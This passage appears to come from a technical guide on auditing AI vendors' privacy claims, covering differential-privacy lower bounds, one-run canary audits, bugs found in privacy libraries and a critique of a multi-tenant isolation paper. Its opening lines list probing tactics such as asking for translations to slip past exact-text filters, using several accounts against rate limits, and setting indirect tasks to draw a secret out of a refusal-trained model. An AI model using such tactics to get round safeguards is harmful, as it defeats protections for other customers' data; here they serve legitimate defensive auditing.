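Probes have to target the weak points of each defence. If a filter blocks exact text, the tester should ask for translations and summaries. If a service limits queries per account, the tester should use several accounts. For a model trained to refuse, the tester should set ordinary tasks whose answers might depend on the secret. For a shared cache, the tester should run timing tests.

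When virtual machines separate customers on one computer, testers need to test the processor itself. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) reports a flaw in an AMD processor that let one virtual machine work out another's recently used memory, one bit at a time, by measuring how long operations took. Testers could not have found this flaw by questioning a pricing assistant.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on epsilon

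A proof of differential privacy covers every attack, not just the ones testers have tried. But the proof applies to an algorithm on paper, and the vendor's code may differ from it. An audit can expose the difference by showing that an attack works better than the claimed epsilon allows.

The auditor trains some models with a particular record and some without it, then runs a membership inference attack on each. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record that the attack correctly identifies. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other models that it wrongly identifies. Differential privacy limits the ratio between them, so

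ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this formula to test a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. Their attack correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained with the image and mistook 174 of the others for such models. From these counts, the formula gives an ε of about 3.3, well above the claimed 0.21.

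Luck could account for part of that, so they calculated how far the true rates might plausibly be from the measured ones. The TPR was almost certainly above 4.491% and the FPR below 0.274%, which gives

ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.8.

The claim was therefore false, with less than a one in ten billion chance of error. Tramèr and colleagues say 1,000 models and about eight hours on one processor would have been enough to reject it with 99% confidence.

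A test must allow for luck. An attack that identifies one model correctly and makes no false identifications has a false positive rate of zero, so the formula gives an infinite epsilon from a single guess. To avoid selecting the luckiest attack and counting its luck as evidence, Tramèr and colleagues also chose their image and the attack's settings in preliminary trials, then discarded the models from those trials.

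If the attack had failed, that would not have confirmed the claim, because the guarantee covers every possible record and the researchers had tried only 25 images before choosing one.

### Auditing with one training run

Few vendors can afford to train a language model a thousand times, but *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit a single run by using many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores the canaries, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and makes no guess about the rest.

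Ignoring δ, a model with a guarantee of ε limits the chance that each guess is right to

*e*^ε / (*e*^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, the auditor's expected accuracy is at most 73%. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. The best estimate of ε is then ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2. Allowing for luck, ε is at least 1.6 with 95% confidence, which contradicts a claim of ε = 1.

Claims of a large ε are much harder to refute this way. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5. To refute a claim of ε = 8, the auditor would need about 9,000 correct guesses in a row.

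The canaries also have to match the unit that the guarantee protects. If the vendor promises an epsilon for each hotel, every canary has to be a whole fictitious hotel with its own documents. With 100 such canaries, about 50 would end up in the training data alongside the 200 real hotels, so about a fifth of the hotels in the data would be fictitious.

Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier with a proven limit of ε = 4. Their method showed that ε was at least 1.8, so the true value could have been anywhere between 1.8 and 4. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) explains why such gaps can remain even with the best possible attack.

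One of their examples is a program that publishes one randomly chosen person's record. It has no privacy guarantee, but the auditor learns about only one canary and has to guess the rest. Another program usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes everything, so a single run will probably miss the leak. A third combines all the records into one result. Someone who knew every record but one could work out the last, but the auditor can't, because coin flips also decided the other records and the auditor doesn't know how they landed. The third example matters for our hotels, since B may know most of the other contributors' data.

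Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, narrowed the gap between the measured lower bound and the theoretical ε by using the canaries' actual scores instead of turning each one into a yes-or-no guess. For an image classifier with a theoretical ε of 8, their method gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. However, the auditor needs the noisy update from every training step, and customers never see those updates.

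### Flaws that audits have found

The method that Tramèr and colleagues tested added 4,096 times too little noise. Its code scaled the noise down by 4,096 because averaging over a batch of 4,096 images reduces each image's influence by that factor. But the code limited each image's influence after the averaging, when the reduction had already happened, so it should not have been counted again. The method's developers accepted the finding. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes.

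Weak audits can miss even serious errors. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a one-run method that detected such an error at every claimed epsilon tested, while an earlier method missed it at larger values. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports that a standard audit of epsilon missed biased noise in DP-SGD code, but a test of the whole trade-off between false alarms and missed detections found it.

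A developer who can see the code can test it directly instead of attacking a finished model. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software twice with the same random numbers, on two datasets that differed in one record. In the second run, they replaced every noisy result with the one from the first. Everything computed from those results should then have been identical in both runs, and the values going into the noise steps should have differed by no more than the code declared.

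An audit of 12 open-source libraries reported 13 violations of differential privacy. In SmartNoise, the code limited extreme values but then used the original data. In Synthcity, one choice of settings reduced the noise to zero. MOSTLY AI's software could spend its privacy budget twice on the same column but count it once. The auditors found no violation in the DP-SGD code of JAX-Privacy, the library used for VaultGemma. That is mildly reassuring, but they warn that a clean result covers only the datasets and parts of the code tested.

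### Reading a 92% success rate

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each department of a company its own model and document store and deletes conversations after use. The paper reports a success rate of 92% for the separation across 55 infrastructure attack tests, and 76.75% for the deletion mechanism. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates, assuming the tests were independent.

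| What they tested | Failures | Failure rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or stealing database passwords | 2 of 35 | 6% | 1–19% |
| Log entries that exposed data | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1–32% |
| Deleting files from the user's device | 3 of 30 | 10% | 2–27% |
| Deleting data from the server | 4 of 30 | 13% | 4–31% |
| Deleting on time | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3–56% |

The first two rows make up the 55 tests, and the 92% is the unweighted average of their success rates, 94% and 90%. The 20 log entries were records that the researchers checked for exposed data, not attacks that the system stopped. None of the 55 tests involved prompting the models. Zhang and colleagues say separately that no prompt extracted another department's data, but they don't say how many they tried.

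A safeguard that stops 94% of password attacks can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 2 in 35 chance of success, someone who makes 35 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 76.75% is the average of four success rates, one of which is an assumed 50% for screen capture. In the three measured tests, 9 of 70 trials failed, or 13%. Even this rate is a poor guide to normal use, where failures would depend on how often apps crash and connections drop.

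The causes of the failures are more useful than the averages. Some files survived because the app crashed before it finished deleting them. The app sent the server only one deletion request, so a network fault could leave data there indefinitely. A large upload and a low-power mode each delayed a deletion timer. The developers could fix much of this by having the app finish interrupted deletions when it restarts and repeat each deletion request until the server confirms it. These results do not fit the paper's claim of "complete session ephemerality".

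### What an outside auditor needs to see

An auditor with only ordinary accounts can plant canaries and measure response times, but can't choose what goes into the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing a released model using texts known to be in its training data and others known not to be. The two sets may differ in date or subject, which can mislead any membership test, so the method also estimates how well someone could tell them apart without the model.

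This correction works only if the sets overlap enough. Hotel A would also need to know that the vendor had trained on its documents, and only the vendor may be able to confirm that.

With the vendor's cooperation, the auditor should first get a list of every place that stores or handles customers' data, including caches, logs and backups. The auditor also needs a test copy of the system, evidence that its code and settings match the live service, and permission to change one hotel's data and rerun the system. A court-appointed monitor such as RealPage's would need these too, because reading source code doesn't show how much a rival's data changes a recommendation.

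To check a claim of differential privacy, the auditor needs the training code, the noise settings, and a record of which firm supplied each document. The vendor must also disclose every training run and published statistic that used the data, because each one uses up more of the privacy budget. For a one-run audit, the auditor must add canaries before training starts. The strongest tests also require the noisy updates from each step or control over the software's random numbers.

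The auditor should choose the canaries and keep them secret, because a vendor that knew them could filter them out. The audit report should give the number of probes on each route and include every test, so that the vendor can't commission five audits and publish only the cleanest. Searches from a second account are easy enough to repeat after every software update, and the vendor can plant new canaries each time it retrains the model.
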